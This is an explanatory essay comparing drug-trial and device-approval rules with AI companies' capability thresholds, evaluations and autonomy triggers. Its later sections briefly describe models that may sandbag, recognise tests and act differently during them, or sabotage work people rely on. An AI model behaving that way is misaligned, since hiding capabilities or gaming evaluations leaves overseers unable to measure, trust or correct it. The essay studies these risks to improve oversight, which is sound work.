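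The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before the Challenger accident. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a failure rate of about 12% per flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that NASA managers put the chance of disaster at one in 100,000.

The people who check an AI agent can become complacent in the same way. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, people caught fewer of the dangerous ones as a session went on. If a clean record makes reviewers less careful, they will catch fewer problems while the record still looks good, and the company may give the agent more autonomy when its checks are weakest.

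Defenders of incident-free time reply that a good reporting system counters this by recording near misses as well as harm. US pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976, and the FAA usually does not penalise someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation. Near misses are also more common than accidents, so they provide evidence sooner.

Near misses are useful only if people treat them as warnings. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants whether to drive a Mars rover through a storm. Those who knew of earlier near misses were more willing to take the risk, apparently because they saw each one as a sign that the system was robust. A list of near misses meant to prevent laxity could therefore encourage it, unless someone has to investigate each one.

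California has changed which near misses companies must report. Companies testing autonomous cars used to report every "disengagement", meaning any time a car left autonomous mode. The DMV now asks only about takeovers after a malfunction or loss of performance that stops the system from driving reliably. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old reports included routine and precautionary takeovers and gave no meaningful insight into safety.

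The old count rewarded companies whose safety drivers were slow to intervene, but the new one may miss cases where a driver takes over because the car is getting too close to a cyclist, even though nothing has broken. Reports of hard braking will cover some of these cases, but the DMV dropped a plan to require permit applicants to explain the cause of each event.

A permissive trigger based on incident-free time gives staff a reason not to report problems, because a report can delay the next stage. The invoice company could reduce this pressure by letting clerks report near misses without restarting the agent's count. If an audit later found a near miss that a clerk had noticed but not reported, the company would restart the count.

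## How drug trials decide on wider use

An incident-free record is of little use for judging a new drug, because seriously ill patients get worse and die whether or not they take it. Drug companies run experiments instead, in a series of phases, and good results in one phase serve as the permissive trigger for the next. The FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, describes four phases:

| Phase | Participants | Main question | What comes next |
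|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | How much can the body tolerate, and what are the immediate side effects? | Phase 2, at a tolerable dose |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Are there signs that the drug works, and what other side effects appear? | A larger trial, designed with these results |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Does the drug help a specific group of patients? | Application for approval |
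| 4 | Several thousand patients, after approval | Do rare or slow harms appear in ordinary use? | Continued sale, new warnings or withdrawal |

Phase 3 trials usually assign patients at random to the drug or to a control group, which gets a placebo or an existing treatment. If more patients die on the drug than in the control group, researchers can attribute the extra deaths to the drug rather than the disease. Even a large trial can miss rare harms, as a small canary release can. A drug that kills one patient in 10,000 has an 86% chance of killing none of the 1,500 patients who take it in a trial, which is one reason monitoring continues after approval.

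The company decides whether to continue after Phases 1 and 2, under FDA oversight. The FDA has 30 days to review the company's plans before the first human trial, and the company must later report new trial plans and serious side effects. The FDA can also delay or stop a trial that exposes people to unreasonable risk, though it rarely uses this protective trigger, called a clinical hold. The FDA alone decides on the last permissive trigger, approval for sale. According to the guide, a company needs adequate data from two large, controlled trials before it applies.

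### The 3+3 dose rule

In Phase 1, researchers have to find a dose without poisoning many people on the way. The most common method in cancer research is the 3+3 design, which *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* traces to a course held in Brussels in 1972. It counts dose-limiting toxicities, side effects serious enough to rule out a higher dose:

1. Researchers treat three patients at the starting dose, one at a time and at least a week apart.
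2. If none of the three has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three patients get the next higher dose.
3. If one of them does, researchers treat three more patients at the same dose. They go up only if none of the additional three has one.
4. If two or more patients at the same dose have one, the trial stops, and researchers take the dose below as the highest tolerable one.

The same count therefore works as a permissive trigger for a higher dose and a protective trigger for stopping. If p is the true chance that a patient has a dose-limiting toxicity, the chance of going up is:

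(1 − p)^3 + 3p(1 − p)^2 × (1 − p)^3

The first term covers three unaffected patients. The second covers one affected patient out of three, followed by three unaffected ones.

| True toxicity rate | Chance that the rule goes up |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 17% |

At a dose that seriously harms 30% of patients, the odds of deciding to proceed are close to 50/50. Cancer researchers usually look for a dose with a toxicity rate of around 20–33%, according to *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs*, so 30% is near the top of what they would accept for very ill people. Results from a few patients can't distinguish a 10% rate from a 30% rate. Even if none of three patients is harmed, the true rate could be as high as 63%, at the usual 95% bound.

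A larger group would make it much easier to tell a toxicity rate of 10% from one of 30%. If researchers treated 30 patients at each dose and raised the dose when at most five had a dose-limiting toxicity, they would raise it 93% of the time when the true rate was 10% and only 8% of the time when it was 30%. But testing the more toxic dose would seriously harm about nine of the 30 patients.

The 3+3 rule partly makes up for its weakness by testing again at every dose. Suppose four successive doses have toxicity rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%. A trial following the rule has about a 32% chance of going past the third dose but only about 5% of going past the fourth. Each wrong step exposes three to six more patients, but because toxicity normally rises with the dose, the next test is likely to reveal the mistake.

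A company could raise an agent's payment limit in similar steps, but it would need to test far larger groups of invoices. If the 3+3 rule were applied to three invoices at a time, an agent that gets one payment in 20 wrong would have about a 97% chance of being promoted. The rule suits Phase 1 cancer trials because the harm being measured is common and usually appears within weeks. Forged invoices may be rare and take months to discover.

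### Repeated looks at the data

A Phase 3 trial can last four years, and researchers have good reasons to look at the results before it ends. If the drug clearly works, the control group should get it too, and if it does harm, nobody should. But each extra look raises the chance of mistaking random variation for a real effect.

Researchers conventionally call a difference between two treatments significant if equally good treatments would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. If the treatments are equally good, a single test at the end of the trial has a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't real. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated that if researchers test repeatedly as the data come in and stop at the first significant result, this chance rises to 8% with two tests, 13% with four, 19% with ten and 37% with a hundred.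 Of 38 cancer trials whose organisers answered his question about stopping early, 22 had no rule for it.

*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) shows the effect with a simulated trial of two equally good treatments. About 41% of the way through, 45 of 143 patients had done well on one treatment and 29 of 143 on the other, a significant difference. Researchers who stopped then would have wrongly concluded that one treatment was better. By the end, the gap was still 16 patients, but it was no longer significant because the groups were much larger.

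The usual remedy is to decide in advance how many looks to take and to demand stronger evidence at each. Statisticians express the evidence as z, the difference between the groups divided by its standard error (roughly, the size of difference that chance alone tends to produce). A single test at the 5% level requires a z of 1.96. The O'Brien–Fleming design sets a very high threshold at first and lowers it as data accumulate. With four evenly spaced looks, the threshold at look k is:

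z = 2.024 × √(4/k)

Lew, Liang and Doros (2015), in *Statistical considerations for stopping systemic lupus erythematosus clinical trials earlier*, give the resulting values of z. The table also shows the significance level each one corresponds to, next to the constant level that Pocock proposed for four looks:

| Look | Share of data | O'Brien–Fleming z | Significance level | Pocock's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
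| 1 | 25% | 4.048 | 0.005% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.862 | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 75% | 2.337 | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 100% | 2.024 | 4.3% | 1.8% |

Both designs keep the overall chance of a false finding at 5%. O'Brien–Fleming makes it almost impossible to stop at the first look unless the effect is enormous, but the final test is nearly as easy to pass as if nobody had looked at the data earlier. A trial that would need 1,000 patients with a single test needs up to 1,024 with this design.

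A trial can still stop early under a strict plan. Investigators in a Brazilian trial of a procedure that removes clots from stroke patients planned to check the results when 25%, 50% and 75% of the data were in, using a different set of boundaries. The first check, at 174 of 690 planned patients, gave p = 0.004, below the stopping limit of 0.0125, so they stopped enrolling. The estimated benefit hardly changed when they added patients who had already enrolled but whose results had not been ready for that check.

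Software companies have the same problem when they check an experiment every morning and ship the new version on the first good day. In simulated A/B tests, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found false-finding rates above 8% with two looks and 11% with four, and O'Brien–Fleming boundaries reduced them to about 5%. For an AI agent, these boundaries matter most when a good result would lead to fewer human checks. A protective trigger can reasonably have a looser threshold, since a false alarm only causes a pause, whereas a false success could leave a bad agent unsupervised.

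### Monitoring committees

A strict boundary doesn't help much if the company can see the results every week and change the plan. Large trials therefore often have a data and safety monitoring board, a committee of people who had no part in designing or running the trial. The board reviews interim results and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial.

The advice of a trial's data monitoring board is normally not binding. Ciolino and colleagues say the board shouldn't follow a statistical boundary mechanically, because it also has to weigh side effects, the quality of the data and results from other trials. The sponsor (the company or institution behind the trial) can overrule the board in principle, but it would then have to defend its decision against a written recommendation from people with less to gain.

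Boards also stop trials when more data are very unlikely to show a benefit. A trial of intensive blood sugar control after a stroke stopped for this reason after enrolling 1,151 of a planned 1,400 patients. About 20.5% of patients on the intensive treatment had a good outcome, compared with 21.6% on the standard one. A company that has spent years on a treatment may find the decision to stop particularly hard to make by itself.

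Pocock recommended keeping interim results partly secret from the doctors treating the patients, because an interesting early difference can change how the doctors behave. They might stop enrolling patients, for example, or steer them towards the treatment that seems to be ahead. The invoice company could do the same so that a clean record doesn't make its clerks less careful. It could give the running error count to someone outside the team that wants the agent promoted, and show it to the clerks only at the planned review.

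### Where commerce enters

*Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) calculated success rates from 10,954 drug development programmes between 2014 and 2023. About 47% of drugs passed Phase 1, 28% of those that reached Phase 2 passed it, 55% passed Phase 3 and 92% of applications won approval. Multiplying these rates gives a drug entering Phase 1 a 6.7% chance of approval. IQVIA (2026), a health data company, reported that industry-wide success rates were holding steady.

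These figures reflect business decisions as well as scientific results. Chancellor names a lack of market potential as a leading reason for abandoning drugs. A study described in adelelopes's *Why So Many Drugs Fail in Phase 3 Clinical Trials* attributes just over 30% of early terminations in Phases 2 and 3 to strategic and business reasons, such as a competitor's better results. *Pharmaceutical Probability of Success* reports a similar share, up to a third, for Phase 1 and 2 trials that ended early between 2005 and 2010.

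Companies have also become stricter in Phase 1. Its success rate fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23, partly because companies now look for early signs of effectiveness there and drop weak drugs before paying for larger trials. A company can stop a safe drug at any phase if it expects poor sales. High expected sales are not supposed to move a drug forward, and the company still has to convince the FDA.

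### Accelerated approval

Companies have a strong commercial incentive to push for early approval, since they can't sell a drug until it is approved. For serious conditions with few treatments, the FDA can grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run a trial to confirm that benefit.

*Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) describes accelerated approval as a response to the HIV crisis, when patients were dying while they waited for trials to finish. The FDA granted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021, and half became full approvals, in a median of 3.2 years. One study cited in the paper estimates that early access to cancer drugs gave 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022.

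But the permissive trigger fires before the best evidence is available, and after that the company has less reason to finish its confirmatory trial quickly. Patients also become less willing to join a trial once they can get the drug from their doctor. In 2022, federal inspectors found that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had missed their original completion dates. The protective trigger was also slow. When the FDA proposed withdrawing Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, the manufacturer appealed, and the process took 30 months.

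Regulators under pressure can also relax a surrogate's threshold. Exondys 51 treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease, by helping the body make a shortened form of a missing protein. Key FDA staff thought patients would need at least 10% of the normal protein level for a benefit to be reasonably likely. In trials, the drug achieved less than 1% and didn't improve results on a walking test, but the FDA approved it in 2016. The manufacturer, Sarepta, missed the deadline for confirmatory data but has continued to sell the drug.

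Congress tightened the rules for accelerated approval in late 2022. The FDA can now require confirmatory trials to be underway before it grants accelerated approval, companies must report on the trials' progress every 180 days, and the FDA can withdraw failed drugs faster. Before the law, "we couldn't say no" if a drug met all the other criteria, an FDA official said at a conference, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The first contested withdrawal under the new powers, of the cancer drug Pepaxto, took seven months.

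Under draft guidance described in Al-Faruque's *Accelerated approval* (2025), a trial counts as underway only if patients are already enrolling and the company has a realistic completion date and evidence of progress towards it. Penn LDI's *Policy Recommendations for Strengthening the Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs* supports this requirement but argues for stronger safeguards.

Even when a confirmatory trial finishes on time, the regulator can approve a drug that fails it. Sarepta's gene therapy for the same disease, Elevidys, missed the main target of its confirmatory trial. Treated patients improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale, compared with 1.9 on placebo, a difference that chance could explain. Some secondary measures looked better, and parents considered those gains important, so the FDA gave Elevidys full approval for children who could walk. It also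 extended accelerated approval to those who couldn't. After several patients died of liver failure, the FDA demanded a halt to shipments, then let treatment resume for patients who could walk.

A company that gives an AI agent more autonomy on provisional evidence could borrow the best part of the 2022 reform and start the follow-up test before the new stage begins. It could also go further and make the permission expire on a fixed date, so that the agent would lose the extra autonomy if the test ran late. Under accelerated approval, by contrast, a drug stays on the market until someone acts to remove it, so delay benefits the seller.

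### How far the analogy goes

The comparison between drugs and AI agents has several limits. A drug is a fixed molecule, so the results of a Phase 3 trial still apply to the pill that patients take ten years later, but an agent's record may no longer apply once its model is replaced. An AI model might also recognise a test and behave differently during it, which a drug can't do.

Control groups carry over better to AI deployments. A canary that splits invoices at random between the agent and the clerk already has a control group, but the comparison works only if cases don't affect each other. If the agent locks the company out of its bank account, the clerk's payments fail too, and comparing the two groups would hide the damage.

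A more serious difference is that people may deliberately try to defeat an AI agent, whereas a disease can at most evolve resistance to a drug. A forger can study a payment agent's published trial for weaknesses, and has more reason to do so once thousands of companies use the agent. A trial may therefore underestimate the failure rate in wider use, even if the trial was large and honest and the agent hasn't changed.

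Later trial phases mostly expose more people to the same drug, but an agent's next stage may also give it new permissions or remove the person who checks its work. Raising the dose in Phase 1 is closer to adding permissions, because the treatment becomes more powerful. Approval resembles removing a reviewer in one respect. Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out that a monitoring board may protect patients in a confirmatory trial but doesn't protect those who get the same drug through their insurance.

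### Change plans for AI devices

The FDA also regulates AI software that works as a medical device, and its rules for that software partly solve the problem of updates. A manufacturer normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but with a predetermined change control plan it can get permission for specific future changes when the FDA first authorises the device. The 2022 reform law provided the legal basis for these plans. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024; current version August 2025) explains what a plan should contain.

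A plan has three parts:

- **The description of modifications** lists the planned changes and how they should affect performance.
- **The modification protocol** sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, including the results it must achieve.
- **The impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks.

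If an update is on the list and passes its test, the manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA again. The test is a permissive trigger whose threshold the FDA has approved in advance. If the manufacturer changes the method or the update misses the threshold, the manufacturer will probably need a new application. Under the guidance, the manufacturer should also explain how it will monitor the updated device and whether it has criteria for going back to the previous version. Such criteria would be a protective trigger.

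One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that helps primary care providers assess skin lesions from photographs. Its plan lets the manufacturer add new smartphones if their cameras meet a minimum specification and the software performs as well as before. A heat-sensing camera would need a new application because the plan doesn't mention it. A version that patients use themselves would also need a new application, however well the software performs, because it introduces new risks and the plan doesn't permit taking the healthcare provider out of the first assessment.

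*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of Fibresolve, which analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on version 1 if some of this information is missing. The researchers, some of whom work for the manufacturer, ran both versions on the same 300 patients. The plan required them to show that version 2 was not worse than version 1 by 10 percentage points or more.

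Version 2 detected 44.6% of patients with the disease, compared with 41.0% for version 1, and correctly cleared 88.0% of patients without it, compared with 86.6%. The differences were too small to prove an improvement, but version 2 passed the test comfortably. At worst, its detection rate could plausibly be 1.2 percentage points lower than version 1's.

The margin was generous, because a loss of 10 points would mean missing nearly a quarter of the patients that version 1 detects. Reusing the same 300 patients makes the comparison precise, but if a manufacturer tried many updates on them, one could eventually pass by luck. Comparing every update with the original authorised version prevents a slow decline in which each version is only slightly worse than the last.

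Plans of this kind are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 machine-learning devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one. They also suit narrow products best. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, whereas a new general-purpose model can change how an agent behaves on every task at once.

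For a narrow agent, the idea could work well. The invoice company could agree in advance that a new model may replace the old one if it makes no more errors than the old one on 5,000 past invoices, including some known forgeries that the developer has never seen. The plan would cover only replacing the model. Raising the payment limit or dropping the clerk's approval would still need a separate decision, with evidence about that stage.

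## Capability evaluations in AI companies' safety policies

A change plan for a medical device sets out in advance which test results will allow an update. Several AI companies have written similar plans for their models, except that a test result usually triggers new safeguards instead of lifting old ones. The plans set capability thresholds, each tied to a dangerous ability. The company promises to test for that ability and to have certain safeguards ready once a model reaches the threshold.

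Suppose a developer worries that its models could help an amateur make a biological weapon. It writes 100 questions about laboratory problems, finds that specialists get 60 right, and sets the threshold for stronger protections at 50. A model that gets 35 right can be released with the usual protections. If the next model gets 58, then before releasing it the developer has to either block dangerous requests and protect the model's weights from theft, or show with slower, better tests that the score is misleading.

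Capability thresholds are mostly protective triggers. A low score lets a release go ahead only because it removes one reason to stop it. In the expected-harm formula, these tests bear mainly on the average harm per uncaught failure, because they measure how much damage a model could do at worst. They don't measure how often it fails at ordinary work, so the model behind the invoice agent might fail every biology test and still pay every forged invoice.

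Replacing a model with a better one can also lower one kind of risk while raising the other. The new model may make fewer mistakes with invoices, so the clerk has reason to check less, but the developer has reason to check more because the model may also give more help to a criminal.

### The three policies

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Anthropic (2026) has revised its policy four times since rewriting it in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on July 8. The comparison below uses the thresholds in the April version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

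| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Helping people with basic technical training make known weapons; helping expert-backed teams make new ones far worse than past catastrophes | High: helping novices make known weapons. Critical: helping experts create new ones | Giving groups with low to medium resources enough help to cause severe harm |
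| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: automating attacks on fairly well-defended targets. Critical: breaking into many hardened systems without human help | Giving substantial help with high-impact attacks |
| AI research | Replacing Anthropic's research staff, or doubling the rate of AI progress | High: like giving every researcher a strong mid-career assistant. Critical: fully automated research | Speeding up AI progress substantially, or automating the work of any of its AI research teams |
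| Loss of control | Sabotage by models that people rely on heavily | No separate threshold | Reasoning that could undermine human control |

Anthropic has since changed the wording of its thresholds for new weapons and for AI research, as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August records.

Under OpenAI's two levels, a model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical levels, so that a test can give warning before a model has the dangerous ability. Google DeepMind also has a threshold for harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour.

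Anthropic's sabotage threshold comes closest to a trigger for a stage of autonomy. It applies when people rely heavily on a model that has extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity to act alone and deceive. A company could therefore cross it by giving the same model more access. Anthropic's risk reports must also cover any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, even if it never releases the model.

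In all three cases, the company that wants to use the model also writes the tests and decides whether the model has reached the threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Under the policy, outside reviewers examine some risk reports and can comment on the decision but not veto it.

### Anthropic's version 3

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to keeping the risk from its models acceptably low, whatever its competitors did. If the required safeguards weren't ready, it would not train or release the model. In February 2026, version 3 replaced this commitment with two lists: the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of other companies, and those it believes the whole industry would need to take, which Anthropic no longer promises to take alone.

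The lists differ most at the AI research threshold. The industry list calls for a strong argument that even teams backed by the most powerful states could not cause catastrophic harm by stealing or misusing the model. Anthropic's own list includes "moonshot" research projects on security, central logs of its AI development that other AI systems will search for problems, and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. These measures are useful, but a company can complete all of them and still be unable to make the argument the industry list calls for.

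Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it announced the new version. First, its tests could not show whether its models were above or below a threshold, which left it in a "zone of ambiguity". Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the stronger safeguards seemed impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND has said that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would likely need help from national security agencies.

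These reasons rest on the argument that if a careful developer stops while its competitors continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The argument is reasonable, but every company in a race can make it, including the least careful. A promise to stop also matters most when a company would lose a lot by stopping, and version 3 lets Anthropic continue in that situation.

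Anthropic kept some conditional promises in an appendix on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which the April text defines as those that cross the AI research threshold:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.
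- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay anything.

These promises don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or Anthropic can't tell whether any are. This is probably the most dangerous case and the most likely. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in that situation. If its argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that competitors already pose, the risk report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest.

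The other two companies also leave themselves room to depart from their commitments. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but it must announce the change and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind presents its measures partly as recommendations whose value depends on other developers adopting them.

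Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told *Time* magazine that he feared the loss of fixed thresholds would let danger build up gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Anthropic answers that it could have kept the thresholds and defined the later safeguards so loosely that it could always comply. It deserves some credit for announcing the change openly instead. But a trigger needs a threshold and an action that follows, and version 3 has weakened the link between them at the highest levels.

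### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic finished the model Claude Mythos Preview and decided not to release it to the public, citing a leap in its ability to hack. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software.

Mythos Preview was a real leap in capability, though the size of the leap varied by measure. Anthropic's best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year on its internal capability index, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, putting it about five months ahead. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI put the model about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but found the practical gain in discovering them less clear.

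No threshold in Anthropic's policy required the restriction, because none of the four concerned cyberattacks. The version that took effect on April 2 had just made explicit that Anthropic may hold back a model even when the policy doesn't require it. The company's leaders therefore made the most prominent protective decision of the year on their own judgement. This supports leaving room for judgement, but also suggests that the thresholds omitted an important risk.

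On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The danger remained, but new safeguards sent some requests to a less capable model. Project Glasswing had also given some defenders two months to make repairs, although many organisations had not taken part.

The potential harm in the formula stayed high while Anthropic tried to raise the catch rate. A capability threshold should work this way, with the timing of a dangerous model's release depending on its safeguards. But the policy contained no figure for how well safeguards against hacking had to work, so an outsider could not have checked in May whether Anthropic was close to a release, or in June whether it had released the model too early.

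Anthropic changed its policy twice between the two releases. According to its version log (Anthropic, 2026), the changes gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more say over outside review and revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The log lists no new threshold for cyberattacks.

Both decisions concerned who could use a model, not how much it could do without approval. A customer who built an invoice agent on Fable 5 still had to decide whether a clerk should approve each payment. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code that August, it relied on its test with planted commands, which was a different kind of evidence.

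### Tests that run out of difficulty

A test saturates when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, is a well-known example. Understanding AI reports that the best scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can get much above 93% without cheating.

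Once models saturate a test, it can no longer show whether they have reached a protective trigger. While models fail a biology test, the developer can argue that they are too weak to help someone make a weapon. Passing removes that argument but doesn't show that the models could help, because answering questions is much easier than growing a virus. This is how Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity" arose. By February 2026, its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly.

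Trials with people give better evidence but take a long time. Hong and colleagues published one that same month, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory. Help from AI models did not significantly affect whether they completed a core set of tasks. The result is somewhat reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but developers had released stronger ones by the time it appeared.

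Tests of autonomous work have the same difficulty. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they take a human. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the estimate was 12 hours, but the upper end of the confidence interval was 60 hours, because the model had solved over 80% of the tasks and few hard ones remained. A company with a 40-hour threshold could not have said with any confidence whether the model was below it.

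METR could write harder tasks, but it would also have to measure how long people take to complete them. If two specialists each attempt 50 new 32-hour tasks, they need 3,200 hours in total, and the next generation of models may arrive before they finish.

When its tests could no longer settle the question, Anthropic asked 16 of its researchers whether Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, and they said no. The company concluded that the model had not crossed its AI research threshold as then defined. It admitted that showing a model is below the threshold was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Researchers who use a model all day know a lot about its weaknesses, but these researchers work for the company that wants to release it, and 16 is a small sample.

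In November 2026, Anthropic judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

### Under-elicitation

A capability evaluation is only informative if the model has good instructions, suitable tools and enough attempts. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation. If the testers do it badly, the score is too low and the protective trigger fires late or not at all.

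Suppose a model finds a working attack in 10% of attempts. A tester who tries once will usually see a failure. An attacker who tries ten times and can recognise a success has a much better chance:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques of this kind. Some lacked best-of-N sampling, in which the model makes several attempts and the tester keeps the best. Others lacked chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model works through a problem in writing before it answers. The company considered the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models' capabilities to be low. That assessment was probably right for the models of 2024, but the omissions show that even a developer with an unusually detailed policy can easily miss standard steps.

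Elicitation also continues after release. Thousands of users look for better instructions and connect the model to new tools, so the same weights may be able to do more months later. A threshold therefore needs a safety margin. Anthropic's first policy mentioned a buffer of sixfold scaling between its warning tests and the dangerous ability. A year later, the company reported that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence and that it had relied on rough predictions instead.

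A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. More attempts and better tools don't help against a model that is hiding what it can do, so testers also need evidence about its conduct.

### Triggers based on forecasts

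A developer that waits until a model demonstrates a dangerous ability may have no time left to build the safeguards. It can instead act when it expects the ability to appear, just as the invoice company might hire a second clerk in November because it expects twice as many invoices in December.

The April text of Anthropic's safety policy gives two ways to meet its AI research threshold. Models could become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or Anthropic could "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the rate it would have without significant help from AI, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the increase.

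Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, which multiplies the effective scale of training by nine. At double the rate, a single year would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. A company can be sued for misleading investors, so it has a reason to be careful about what it says in such a filing.

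Five days earlier, METR had published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which it had access to internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the speed-up. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Well-specified tasks are only part of what the threshold covers, and AI does especially well on them. The estimate therefore suggests that the "expect" condition was not premature, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic had already met the "observe" condition.

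A forecast is good enough for a protective trigger, because if progress turns out slower than Anthropic expected, the company will only have improved its security and logs somewhat early. But a forecast is a poor basis for a permissive trigger. A company that stops checking its agent because the next version will probably be reliable has removed the safeguard before it has evidence of that reliability.

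The weakness of Anthropic's forecast is that outsiders could neither predict it nor check it later. A company that prefers to delay its safeguards can always forecast slightly less progress. Anthropic could make this harder by publishing a numerical forecast in advance, for example that its best model will gain more than 27 points on its capability index over the next twelve months, twice the earlier trend. Outsiders could then compare the forecast with the actual gain.

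The April text also applies its promises about competitors to models that cross the threshold. The first promise applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that it is alone in the lead, which it can hardly have with several companies at the frontier. The second applies only if it has strong evidence about every competitor's safety case. Under that wording, the announcement probably committed Anthropic to more work on safeguards and reporting but not to any delay.

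Critics thought this was far from enough. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news summary.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that the danger depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

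### Perplexity as a shared limit

Saturated tests and private forecasts leave AI companies without a common measure of how far they have come. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one on November 22, 2026. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns from a huge body of writing and code. The model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and testers look at the probability it gave to the token that actually came:

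Loss = −(average of ln(probability of the actual next token))

Perplexity = e^loss

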